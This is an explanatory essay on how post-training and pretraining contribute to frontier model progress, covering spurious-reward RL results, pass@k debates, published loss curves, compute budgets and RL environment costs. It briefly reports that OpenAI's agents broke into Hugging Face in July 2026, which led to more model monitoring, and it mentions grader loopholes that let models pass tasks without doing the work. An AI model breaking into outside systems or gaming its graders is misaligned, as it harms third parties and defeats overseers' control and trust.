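*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) showed how easily a strong starting model can make a training method look good. Reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Math-7B raised its MATH-500 score by about 21 points with random rewards, about 24 with rewards for wrong answers, and 29 with rewards for correct answers. The random and wrong-answer rewards often did nothing for Llama and OLMo models.

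Shao and colleagues' explanation is that this Qwen model already often solved problems by writing out code, and did better when it did so, even though it couldn't run the code. Training made this approach more common, from about 65 per cent of answers to more than 90, whatever the reward. The training algorithm limits how far each update can go, which favours behaviour that is already likely.

Much of the small-budget literature, including s1 and LIMO, uses Qwen models. Those two used worked examples rather than rewards, so this mechanism doesn't apply to them, but a large gain on one model family may still be due more to what that family learned in pretraining than to the training method. A convincing experiment should test several families and, if it uses reinforcement learning, include a run with random rewards.

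### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

To find out whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new, researchers often let it try each problem many times. The measure pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, then for one problem:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In an invented test with two problems, the tuned model is far better on a single attempt but worse when both models may try 100 times:

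| | Chance of solving problem A | Chance of solving problem B | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | 93% |
| Tuned model | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

Training has made the model reliable on A, but it has lost its occasional success on B.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with RLVR outperformed their base models when allowed one or a few attempts but did worse when allowed many. This held across several model families, training algorithms and kinds of task. The base models could also already produce the reasoning that the trained models used. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what RLVR can achieve. With distillation, by contrast, a student model could learn patterns of reasoning from its teacher that its own base model lacked.

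Lucky guesses are one reason to be cautious about results at high values of k. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would solve 63 per cent of the problems at least once in 1,000 attempts. But guessing can't explain the coding results, because a program has to pass tests.

A high pass@k is also of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right. When Guo and colleagues took the most common of GPT-4o's 64 answers to each AIME 2024 problem, its score rose only from 9.3 to 13.4 per cent. Making an occasional success dependable is therefore worth a lot commercially, even if the ability isn't new.

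Other researchers dispute the limit itself. Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the starting model failed however many times it tried. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest, and longer training helped. But the starting model was small and already distilled from R1, so the result doesn't show that a large base model would gain as much. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can go beyond the base model when it follows a curriculum, usually an ordering of tasks from easy to hard. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, published a month earlier, argues instead that reinforcement learning selects among behaviours the model already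 has.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so strictly speaking it can produce any answer. Suppose a problem takes five steps, and the base model has a 1 per cent chance of getting each one right. Its chance of solving the whole problem is one in 10 billion, too low for a correct solution to turn up in any realistic number of attempts. If training on easier problems raises the chance for each step to 90 per cent, the chance of solving the whole problem becomes 59 per cent. For practical purposes that is a new ability, even though the base model could already produce each step occasionally.

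This suggests that Yue and colleagues' finding is most reliable for short runs on problems the base model can sometimes solve, which are the runs small budgets usually cover. Longer training on a well-chosen sequence of tasks may add abilities, but it costs more. Distillation can add them cheaply, but only after another developer has paid to train the teacher. Without either, spending a few thousand dollars, or even R1's $294,000, mostly makes the model more reliable at what the base model can already do. Companies that build on open-weight models can get the base model for free, so their costs can be low even though the abilities they sell were expensive to create.

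## Frontier models that share a base but differ in ability

Small-budget experiments are weak evidence of how much post-training matters at the leading laboratories, which start from much stronger base models and keep most details of their training secret. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published the pretraining losses of their models, going back to GPT-3.5 and Claude 1. Several of these models have almost the same loss but very different benchmark scores. Better next-token prediction can't explain much of that difference, so post-training is the natural explanation. But OpenAI's loss also began to fall much faster in 2026, so better pretraining explains more of the improvement in the newest models.

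### What the two companies measured

OpenAI published its figures on 22 November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues that most AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text, so laboratories should track how good the predictor is. OpenAI tested its base models on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of their training. Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), replied with the losses of the Claude models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Anthropic also used its own code, according to the Japanese news report *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026).

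GPT-4o has a loss of about 0.904 on OpenAI's test, which means it typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 40 per cent (e^−0.904 ≈ 0.40). GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, has a loss of 0.761, or a typical probability of 47 per cent.

Anthropic and OpenAI measured the losses of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o on different text, and *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) notes that they also used different units. Only the shapes of the two loss curves can be compared, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's loss of 0.279 doesn't show that it predicts text better than GPT-4o.

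Even on the same text, the loss depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If a model's errors over a file add up to 900, the average loss is 0.90 when the tokenizer cuts the file into 1,000 tokens and 1.00 when it cuts the file into 900 longer ones, although the model predicts the file equally well in both cases. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that its chart doesn't correct for this. If so, GPT-4o may be a better predictor relative to GPT-4 than the chart suggests.

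The loss is useful here because it excludes the effects of post-training. Kaplan points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Reasoning at length doesn't lower it either, according to overfeed.news' summary of OpenAI's post, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

To measure the finished models, Kaplan used Anthropic's version (AECI) of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report with detailed figures from Anthropic's charts. Comparisons between the two companies therefore favour Claude. Scores on the two indices also differ, with Claude Fable 5.1 at 174.6 on the AECI but 164 on the ECI, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on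 math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

### Equal loss, unequal scores

The table lists the most informative cases. Losses are comparable only within a company.

| Model | Released | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
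| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |

("Claude 3.6 Sonnet" is a common name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.)

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1, which OpenAI trained to reason at length, scores 15.5 points higher. o3 had more reasoning training and scores another 6.5 points higher, though its loss is only 0.002 lower. The 22-point gain took eleven months. For scale, Epoch AI's trend for the best models on the ordinary ECI is 16.6 points a year.

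GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's attempt to improve its models mainly through more pretraining. Its loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and it scores 10 points higher, so the extra pretraining helped. However, o3 has a higher loss than GPT-4.5 and still scores 12 points more, so it's unlikely that o3 did well simply because of a better base model.

Anthropic's models show the gains from ordinary post-training and reasoning training separately. Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which had no reasoning mode, improved on its predecessor by 2.9 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a reasoning mode and improved by another 7.6 points. Their equal losses support Ho and Berg's assumption that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the older model with reasoning training added.

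According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that a model's loss usually determines the minimum level of its abilities but not the maximum. A developer with a good base model can count on a certain level of ability, and further post-training can raise the model well above it.

### Other explanations for the gap

Some of the difference comes from inference compute, because o1 and o3 reason at length before answering and GPT-4o doesn't. At a fixed price per answer, the gain would be smaller than 22 points.

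OpenAI and Anthropic may also have continued pretraining between releases. If they had trained on more text of every kind, the loss should have fallen, but it hardly changed. However, a test on code could miss the effect of extra training on other subjects. In the *EvoLM* experiments, extra mathematical text before post-training made a large difference. Two base models that predict code equally well may therefore respond very differently to reasoning training in mathematics.

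Loss is also an imperfect measure of how good a base model is. 机器之心 lists several ways a developer could raise the loss without making the finished model worse, such as changing how quickly training updates shrink towards the end of pretraining, or adding a second training objective. These examples concern deliberate manipulation, but ordinary changes to a training recipe could have the same effect. The 0.026 gap in loss between GPT-4.5 and o3 might therefore overstate or understate how much their bases differ in quality.

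The choice of benchmarks matters too, because many of them test mathematics, coding and other subjects where reinforcement learning helps most. In Lee's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the ECI overall, but 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. The overall score does not show this six-point spread, which is half the gap between GPT-4.5 and o3. An index with more writing and factual recall would probably narrow that gap, and might reverse it.

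Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI acknowledges using only a small amount of held-out text. The small sample affects comparisons between models less than individual losses, because every model had to predict the same text, and an unusually difficult file would raise all their losses. Still, with so little text, a difference of 0.002 is probably meaningless. A more serious risk is that a small sample of one company's code is a poor guide to how well the models predict other text.

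None of these explanations accounts for the whole pattern. Between mid-2024 and early 2025, both companies' models improved greatly with almost no change in loss, and most of that improvement probably came from post-training and the longer reasoning it made useful. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, and infers that, except for the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

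That probably understates the contribution of pretraining. The change of tokenizer makes comparisons with GPT-4 uncertain, and base models can get cheaper even when the loss stays flat. GPT-4o cost much less to use than GPT-4, so OpenAI may have used some of its pretraining progress to reach the same loss with a less expensive model. A cheaper base model also makes reinforcement learning cheaper to run.

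### Why GPT-5 used less training compute

GPT-5, released in August 2025, was probably the first main GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI got a better return from expanding post-training on a smaller model than from using a larger one.

Epoch AI illustrates the saving with round numbers. Suppose a model like GPT-4.5 costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. If reasoning methods let a developer match its performance with a tenth of the pretraining, pretraining costs $20 million and post-training still costs $2 million. The total falls from $202 million to $22 million.

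These figures are not OpenAI's actual costs. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 may have cost closer to the $500 million or so that xAI spent on training Grok 4, and the tenfold saving is a rough estimate that varies by benchmark. The figures also cover only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research computing was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall than developing GPT-4.5.

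OpenAI could presumably have done even better by applying the new post-training methods to GPT-4.5 itself, but according to Epoch AI, it lacked the time. Reinforcement learning runs the model repeatedly on training tasks, so each experiment is slower and more expensive with a larger model, and good tasks take time to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had expected a GPT-5 since late 2023. A smaller model was also cheaper to serve, although Epoch AI isn't sure how much that mattered.

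Other laboratories seem to have made similar choices. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times its training compute. Over the same period, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year. Some of those runs produced models no better than their rivals.

Epoch AI expected this to be temporary because post-training had started from such a small base. It cited an estimate that developers could increase reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that pace, the $2 million in the example would become $20 million after four months and $200 million after eight, as much as the original pretraining. Tripling post-training again would then mean spending roughly $600 million, so further gains would no longer be cheap. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute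 than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5, unless a shortage of good text or training tasks prevented it.

The published losses don't show whether this forecast about compute was right. OpenAI plotted loss against date, so a lower loss could come from a larger training run, better methods or both. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. The losses do fit Epoch AI's broader expectation that OpenAI would return to improving its base models.

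### The fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's figures for METR. Pretraining loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The fit excludes OpenAI's newest internal model, which has an even lower loss of 0.732.

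The factor of seven depends on how the trend lines are drawn. METR gives a range of about four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. GPT-4.5 complicates the comparison because its loss was well below the trend in early 2025. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5 only matched it a year or so later, so part of the improvement in 2026 recovered a level that OpenAI had already reached. If we compare only GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by about 0.018 a year between the first two and 0.066 a year between the last two, which is still nearly four times as fast.

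gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the base model known as Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had fixed its problems, it could combine that research with computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. On this account, the steep fall is a one-time catch-up and should slow down.

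If gw is right, the flat losses of 2023 to 2025 would also partly reflect OpenAI's difficulties with pretraining, which makes them weaker evidence that pretraining had little left to offer. Post-training would have looked especially good in those years because pretraining, the main alternative, had stalled.

Toby Ord raised a different concern, that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement. The test text is code, which laboratories have increasingly concentrated on in training. A newer model could therefore predict OpenAI's codebase much better without improving similarly on other text. Mowshowitz thinks an artefact is possible but doubts it.

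Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some indirect evidence against Ord's explanation. Ivanov measured the losses of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models on web pages, code and a mixture of other text, all written after the models' training data ended. The losses on the three collections were strongly correlated, and the main result hardly changed with the choice of text. This makes it less likely that loss on code is badly misleading in general. But Ivanov couldn't test OpenAI's models, and an artefact specific to OpenAI's training data or codebase would not show up in open-weight models.

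Anthropic's curve is a better check, though the result is ambiguous. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because it had kept falling in earlier years. Figures from 机器之心 are consistent with this. The loss fell by about 0.020 a year between Claude 1 in March 2023 (0.313) and Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 (0.250). It then fell by 0.043 a year, about double the earlier rate, between Mythos Preview and Anthropic's best internal model in November (0.225). About half of that later drop came from unreleased models, since the best released model, Claude Fable 5.2, has a loss of 0.237. Any jump just before April would count towards the earlier rate, not the later one. Anthropic's data therefore support some acceleration, but far less than a factor of seven.

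### Why benchmark scores did not speed up to match

Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a sharp acceleration in OpenAI's scores in 2026. If loss measured ability directly, those scores should have risen much faster.

GPT-4.5's AECI is 10 points higher than GPT-4o's, and its loss is 0.028 lower. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 0.141 lower than o3's, so at the same rate it should score about 50 points more than o3, even if OpenAI's post-training had not improved. Its AECI is 176.4, only 27 points above o3's. The rate comes from a single pair of models, and some of GPT-4.5's advantage may have come from newer post-training. Still, the shortfall suggests that a given reduction in loss now adds fewer points, or that the measured loss overstates the improvement in OpenAI's base models.

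In an unfinished research note from 5 December, which Techkoll summarises, METR suggested another possible explanation. Models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while the loss stays almost flat. Both capability indices let models use as many tokens as they need. On this hypothesis, OpenAI's models improved in 2024 and 2025 mainly by learning to use longer reasoning, then in 2026 improved more through better prediction. Overall capability could rise steadily while the source of the gains changed. For this to explain the whole mismatch, gains from longer reasoning would have had to slow down just as pretraining sped up.

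The timing of earlier changes supports the first half of the hypothesis. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that after April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared, the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast as in the two years before. OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat then, so better pretraining probably did not cause the speedup.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* adds that only OpenAI's models started improving faster in 2024. Anthropic's sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, which might mean that Anthropic adopted large-scale reasoning training later. Anthropic's speedup is harder to interpret, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had some reasoning training in February 2025 and Anthropic's base models kept improving over the following year.

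Ivanov tried to separate the two sources of progress directly. The method fits the ECI scores of the 19 open-weight models with a formula of this form:

ECI score = constant − a × (base model's loss) + b × (release date in years)

Ivanov estimates that b, the yearly improvement among models whose bases predict text equally well, is 6.9 points. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52 per cent of the progress (95 per cent confidence interval: 35 to 75 per cent) happened without a lower loss. That share includes the effect of anything that improves scores over time without changing the loss, such as better post-training or longer answers.

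The gain of 6.9 points a year is much smaller than OpenAI's gain of about 24 points a year between GPT-4o and o3, at nearly constant loss. One likely reason is that all the models Ivanov compares can already reason at length, so the 6.9 points leave out the large initial gain from learning to do so. The models were released between January 2025 and July 2026, and Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to closed models.

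Anthropic's 2026 figures allow a rough version of the same test on closed models. 机器之心 lists both a released model and an unreleased one for August and September.

| Month in 2026 | Released model | Its loss | Its AECI | Internal model's loss | Internal model's AECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| September | Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 | 0.231 | 181.8 |

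Models from the same month probably had access to similar post-training methods. Each month the internal model had a lower loss and scored higher, by 1.2 points in August and 4.4 in September. Post-training still mattered. Fable 5.2 scored 179.4, which was 3.6 points higher than August's internal model, though their losses were almost the same. Opus 5.5 also beat that model despite having a higher loss.

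Anthropic's best score rose by 16.4 points between June, when Fable 5 scored 169.9 with a loss of 0.250, and November, when the internal model scored 186.3 with a loss of 0.225. At the rates from the two pairs, the lower loss would account for between 3 and 9 of those points, leaving at least 7 for post-training and everything else. This estimate rests on only two pairs, and Anthropic may have post-trained its internal models less thoroughly than the ones it released. But the range is compatible with Ivanov's estimate for open-weight models, in which about half the progress came with a lower loss. Better base models therefore seem to account for a substantial part of recent progress, perhaps as much as half, a much larger share than when OpenAI went from GPT-4o to o3.

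## What laboratories spend on each stage

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI infrastructure, estimates that pretraining fell from 67 per cent of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 7 per cent in late 2026, while post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 55 per cent. Despite this shift, better base models may account for as much as half of recent progress.

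### How far to trust the estimate

The estimate is the only one here that divides the two companies' compute by training stage. Lambert, who showed the SemiAnalysis chart in a November 2026 talk, notes that the later quarters are estimates.

An outsider can estimate a laboratory's total compute reasonably well from its chip purchases and data-centre leases, and can use its revenue and prices to estimate roughly how much of that compute serves customers. Dividing the rest between stages is much harder, because outsiders can't see which jobs the chips are running. Analysts have to rely on what insiders say or on assumptions about how the laboratory trains its models.

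Some work also fits more than one category. Suppose a laboratory uses 15 per cent of its compute to have models write and filter text for the next pretraining run. If an analyst counts this as post-training, the split might be 55 per cent for post-training and 7 per cent for pretraining. If the analyst counts it as pretraining, the split becomes 40 and 22 per cent, and the ratio of post-training to pretraining falls from about 8:1 to less than 2:1.

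The two companies' spending is also hard to combine because both sell their models through other companies' clouds. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic pays for the computing behind these sales, whereas OpenAI did not before 2026. Simply adding the two companies' bills would therefore miss some of the compute that served OpenAI's models and overstate the share used for training.

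These problems make the exact shares unreliable, but they are unlikely to account for an elevenfold rise in post-training's share, so that share probably did increase.

Companies such as OpenAI can spend more on pretraining even as its share of their budgets shrinks, because their total spending is growing quickly. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that OpenAI's spending triples each year. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2026, threefold annual growth would multiply total spending by about 20, and fourfold growth by about 45. If SemiAnalysis's shares also hold for dollars, spending over that period rose two- to fivefold on pretraining and 225- to 500-fold on post-training.

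### What the accounts show

Anthropic published its finances in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law requires before a company offers shares to the public. It filed the form on 26 October and added third-quarter results a week later. The 2026 figures may be unaudited, because US rules require audits only for full-year accounts. Anthropic is still legally liable for serious errors in them, so they are stronger evidence than an outside estimate.

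Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of this went to research and development. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) estimates that less than a third went to serving customers, which would be under $3 billion.

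Anthropic spent $9.863 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, about 78 per cent more than in the second, according to Sacra's company profile of Anthropic (2026). It had spent $433 million in the whole of 2023. Higher prices explain some of the increase from the second quarter, because $5 billion of the total was for short-term computing, which cost much more than similar capacity under long contracts. 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元* (2026) reports that compute and infrastructure spending rose from 48 to 58 per cent of revenue.

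These reported figures support the view that Anthropic uses most of its compute to develop models, but none of them separates pretraining from post-training.

The same is true of Epoch AI's breakdown, which compares Anthropic with two smaller Chinese companies. The table gives the spending on each item in millions of dollars and as a share of total expenses.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
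|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 4,100 (42%) | 142 (45%) | 183 (59%) |
| Inference compute | 2,700 (28%) | 38 (12%) | 9 (3%) |
| Staff | 2,900 (30%), including other costs | 48 (15%) | 72 (23%) |
| Other | – | 86 (27%) | 48 (15%) |

The Chinese companies' figures come from documents they published when they listed their shares. Epoch AI took Anthropic's figures from press reports and calls them somewhat speculative. Anthropic's figures imply that inference accounted for about 40 per cent of its compute spending in 2025. If that share was less than a third in the first half of 2026, research spending must have grown faster than inference spending, in a period when revenue was 14 times that of a year earlier.

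Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measurements that would help the public follow AI development. For the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, the company published estimates that safety work used about 6 per cent of its research compute and AI-driven research about 12 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Both categories could include work on either training stage, so the figures don't show how Anthropic divides compute between pre-training and post-training. They also cover only one week, which may not be typical.

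The available figures for OpenAI are less detailed. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. The $50 billion covers all uses of compute. Denain and Wu's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 separates experiments from final training runs, but not pretraining from post-training.

Their estimate still helps interpret SemiAnalysis's. If final runs still take only about a tenth of research compute, most of the 55 per cent that SemiAnalysis attributes to post-training must go to experiments, unreleased teacher models and other preparation. A laboratory's post-training budget can therefore be many times larger than the cost of post-training the model it releases.

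### Shares for individual models

Published figures for single models are much lower than 55 per cent. Post-training added less than 2 per cent to the pretraining compute of the largest InstructGPT model. DeepSeek reported that post-training took 0.2 per cent of V3's GPU-hours, excluding those used for the teacher model. R1's reasoning training added about 5 per cent to V3's total GPU-hours.

Olmo 3 used a higher share of its computing time for post-training, which took 19 per cent as much time as pretraining, or about 29 per cent counting the later extension of its reinforcement learning. These figures include some evaluation and trials of different settings, which other developers' totals may leave out.

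The share of GPU-hours spent on reinforcement learning depends heavily on what a developer is trying to do. In the two language-specific projects from 2026, it was only 1.4 per cent for the Indian-language model, whose developers were mainly adding knowledge, but most of the total for the Cantonese models.

These models are a poor guide to spending at OpenAI and Anthropic. Lambert argues that reinforcement learning at the frontier uses far more compute than smaller runs suggest, mainly because the tasks take much longer.

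### Where the compute goes

Lambert's talk includes data from Microsoft AI on how long its models worked on each kind of task during reinforcement learning. The figures cover a million attempts from one day of a production run.

| Task | Median time per attempt | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Questions about images | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Mathematics and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
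| Using tools | 12 minutes | 13 |
| Competitive programming | 34 minutes | 1 |
| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
| Web development | 58 minutes | 104 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

(In each turn the model writes something, such as a command, and may then receive a result.)

A software engineering attempt takes about 13 times as long as one in mathematics. Lambert thinks attempts of an hour or more probably involve millions of tokens. Lambert doesn't consider Microsoft to be at the frontier, and the leading laboratories may be training on tasks that take days.

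Long attempts also make each token more expensive. While a model generates text, the chip stores intermediate results for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. This store, called the KV cache, grows with the length of the attempt. A chip with enough memory for 100 attempts of 10,000 tokens has room for only one attempt of a million tokens. Chips generate text efficiently when they work on many attempts at once, so a chip with only a few in memory runs far below its peak speed.

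Checking a model's work adds to the cost. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem for almost nothing, but judging a research report usually requires another language model to read the report and perhaps the steps that led to it.

Laboratories also use models to monitor other models. OpenAI expanded on this after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. According to Lambert, OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much compute as the inference being monitored.

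The software that the model works on also needs computing power. Running a program's tests, for example, mostly uses ordinary processors (CPUs) rather than AI chips. *SemiAnalysis最新访谈* (张) reports that Dylan Patel, SemiAnalysis's founder, thinks agents and reinforcement learning have increased demand for CPUs, but that CPUs are still worth far less than the AI chips in the same servers. This part of the cost is therefore probably small.

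### The cost of one training step

A worked example shows how these costs add up. In one step of reinforcement learning, the model attempts a batch of tasks and then updates its parameters once. The assumptions are:

- The model uses 100 billion parameters for each token.
- A step contains 32 tasks with 16 attempts at each, as in DeepSeek's R1-Zero, so 512 attempts in all.
- An attempt takes 10,000 tokens in mathematics and a million in software engineering.
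- Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes another 6.
- A chip costs $2.50 an hour and can perform 10^15 FLOP a second at its peak. It reaches 5 per cent of that speed when generating and 40 per cent when training or reading.
- In software engineering, a grader of the same size reads each attempt once, and monitoring adds 20 per cent to the cost of generation.

For software engineering, the model generates 512 million tokens, which takes 2 × 10^11 × 5.12 × 10^8, or about 10^20 FLOP. At 5 per cent of peak speed, a chip performs 1.8 × 10^17 FLOP an hour, so generation takes about 570 chip-hours and costs $1,420. The same method gives the other costs.

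| | Mathematics step | Software engineering step |
|---|---|---|
| Generating attempts | $14 | $1,420 |
| Training on them | $5 | $530 |
| Grading | Almost nothing | $180 |
| Monitoring | None | $280 |
| Total | About $20 | About $2,400 |

Ten thousand training steps would cost about $200,000 in mathematics and $24 million in software engineering. The mathematics figure, about $20 a step, is realistic. R1-Zero's 10,400 steps cost DeepSeek about $19 each, although its model used only about a third as many parameters per token as the estimate assumes. The software engineering figure may be too low, because the rule of 2 FLOP per parameter omits the computation needed to compare each new token with all the earlier ones, which becomes substantial in very long attempts.

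The software engineering step costs more mainly because its attempts are 100 times longer, which multiplies the cost of both generation and training by 100. Grading and monitoring add less than a quarter to the step's cost. If all 16 attempts at a task fail, the laboratory spends about $75 and the model learns nothing from them.

Time is another constraint. If each step had to wait 93 minutes for its attempts to finish, 10,000 steps would take about 21 months. Laboratories can avoid much of this delay by starting new attempts before the old ones have finished, or by taking fewer steps with more attempts in each. Both approaches need many chips running at once, so a developer with a small cluster can't expect to finish the same training while the model is still useful.

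### The market for tasks and environments

Reinforcement learning also requires training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model can act and a grader can score the result. An environment for a software task might contain a copy of a company's code with a bug in it, the tools an engineer would use, and tests that pass only when the bug is fixed. Someone has to build the environment, write the task, confirm that it is solvable, and close any loopholes that would let the model pass without doing the work.

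许 reports in *SemiAnalysis最新对谈* that SemiAnalysis's analysts expect the leading laboratories' data budgets to exceed $10 billion in 2026. The analysts also say that a high-quality software engineering task can now cost more than $10,000. At $10,000 each, the $294,000 that DeepSeek spent on R1's training runs would buy 29 tasks.

These figures come from a discussion among analysts rather than from company accounts, and SemiAnalysis also produced the estimate of compute shares, so the two aren't independent evidence. Anthropic's finances allow a rough check. R&D World puts the company's total research and development spending at $9.74 billion for the first half of 2026. If research used at least two-thirds of the $8.945 billion compute bill, or about $6 billion, at most $3.8 billion was left for salaries, data and everything else. Anthropic could have spent a billion dollars or more on data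 in those six months, but probably not several billion. That is consistent with the industry spending $10 billion in a year, but doesn't confirm it.

The highest prices can't be typical. The 10,000 steps in the example would use 320,000 tasks, or 32,000 if the model practised on each one ten times. At $10,000 each, 32,000 tasks would cost $320 million, about 13 times the $24 million spent on computing. At $500 each, they would cost $16 million. A laboratory has good reason to save the most expensive tasks for skills it can't teach any other way, and to produce the rest automatically. These figures cover a single run, but a laboratory can also reuse good tasks to train its next model.

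The business case for expensive software tasks is fairly clear. 许 reports that programming brings in more than 70 per cent of frontier laboratories' API revenue, the money they earn when other companies' software uses their models. Sacra reports that usage charges alone brought Anthropic $26.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If better tasks raised revenue of that size by 4 per cent, they would add about $1 billion.

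### How a cheap stage became an expensive one

The first round of reasoning training improved models substantially for little extra compute, so laboratories had good reason to do more. Each further gain cost more. The models stopped learning from the easiest tasks, so laboratories needed longer and more specialised ones, which made both the models' attempts and the training data more expensive.

The simple budget model with logarithmic gains leads to the same result. Once a laboratory has divided its money well, it spends a large amount on post-training, and another dollar spent there gains no more than a dollar spent elsewhere, even though the early gains were cheap.

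In SemiAnalysis's figures for late 2026, post-training receives 89 per cent of the compute used for pretraining and post-training combined. That is well above the best share for reinforcement learning in the chess experiments, which was between 5 and 32 per cent. If the laboratories are dividing their budgets well and the simple model holds, a tenfold increase in post-training would have to be worth almost eight times as much to them as a tenfold increase in pretraining.

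That is possible for the skills that customers pay for most, but a good part of the difference probably comes from counting a year's budget rather than one model's. A laboratory can use the same base model several times, for successive releases or for a set of specialised models. If it spends $70 million pretraining a base model and then $70 million post-training each of eight models from it, post-training accounts for 89 per cent of the total, even though pretraining the base model cost as much as post-training any one of the eight.

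Total spending has also grown for reasons other than high returns on post-training. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times that of a year earlier, and investors were willing to pay for capacity well ahead of demand. Sacra reports that the company had about $895 billion in future purchase and lease commitments by the time it amended its filing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. These contracts cover computing for every purpose, including serving customers.

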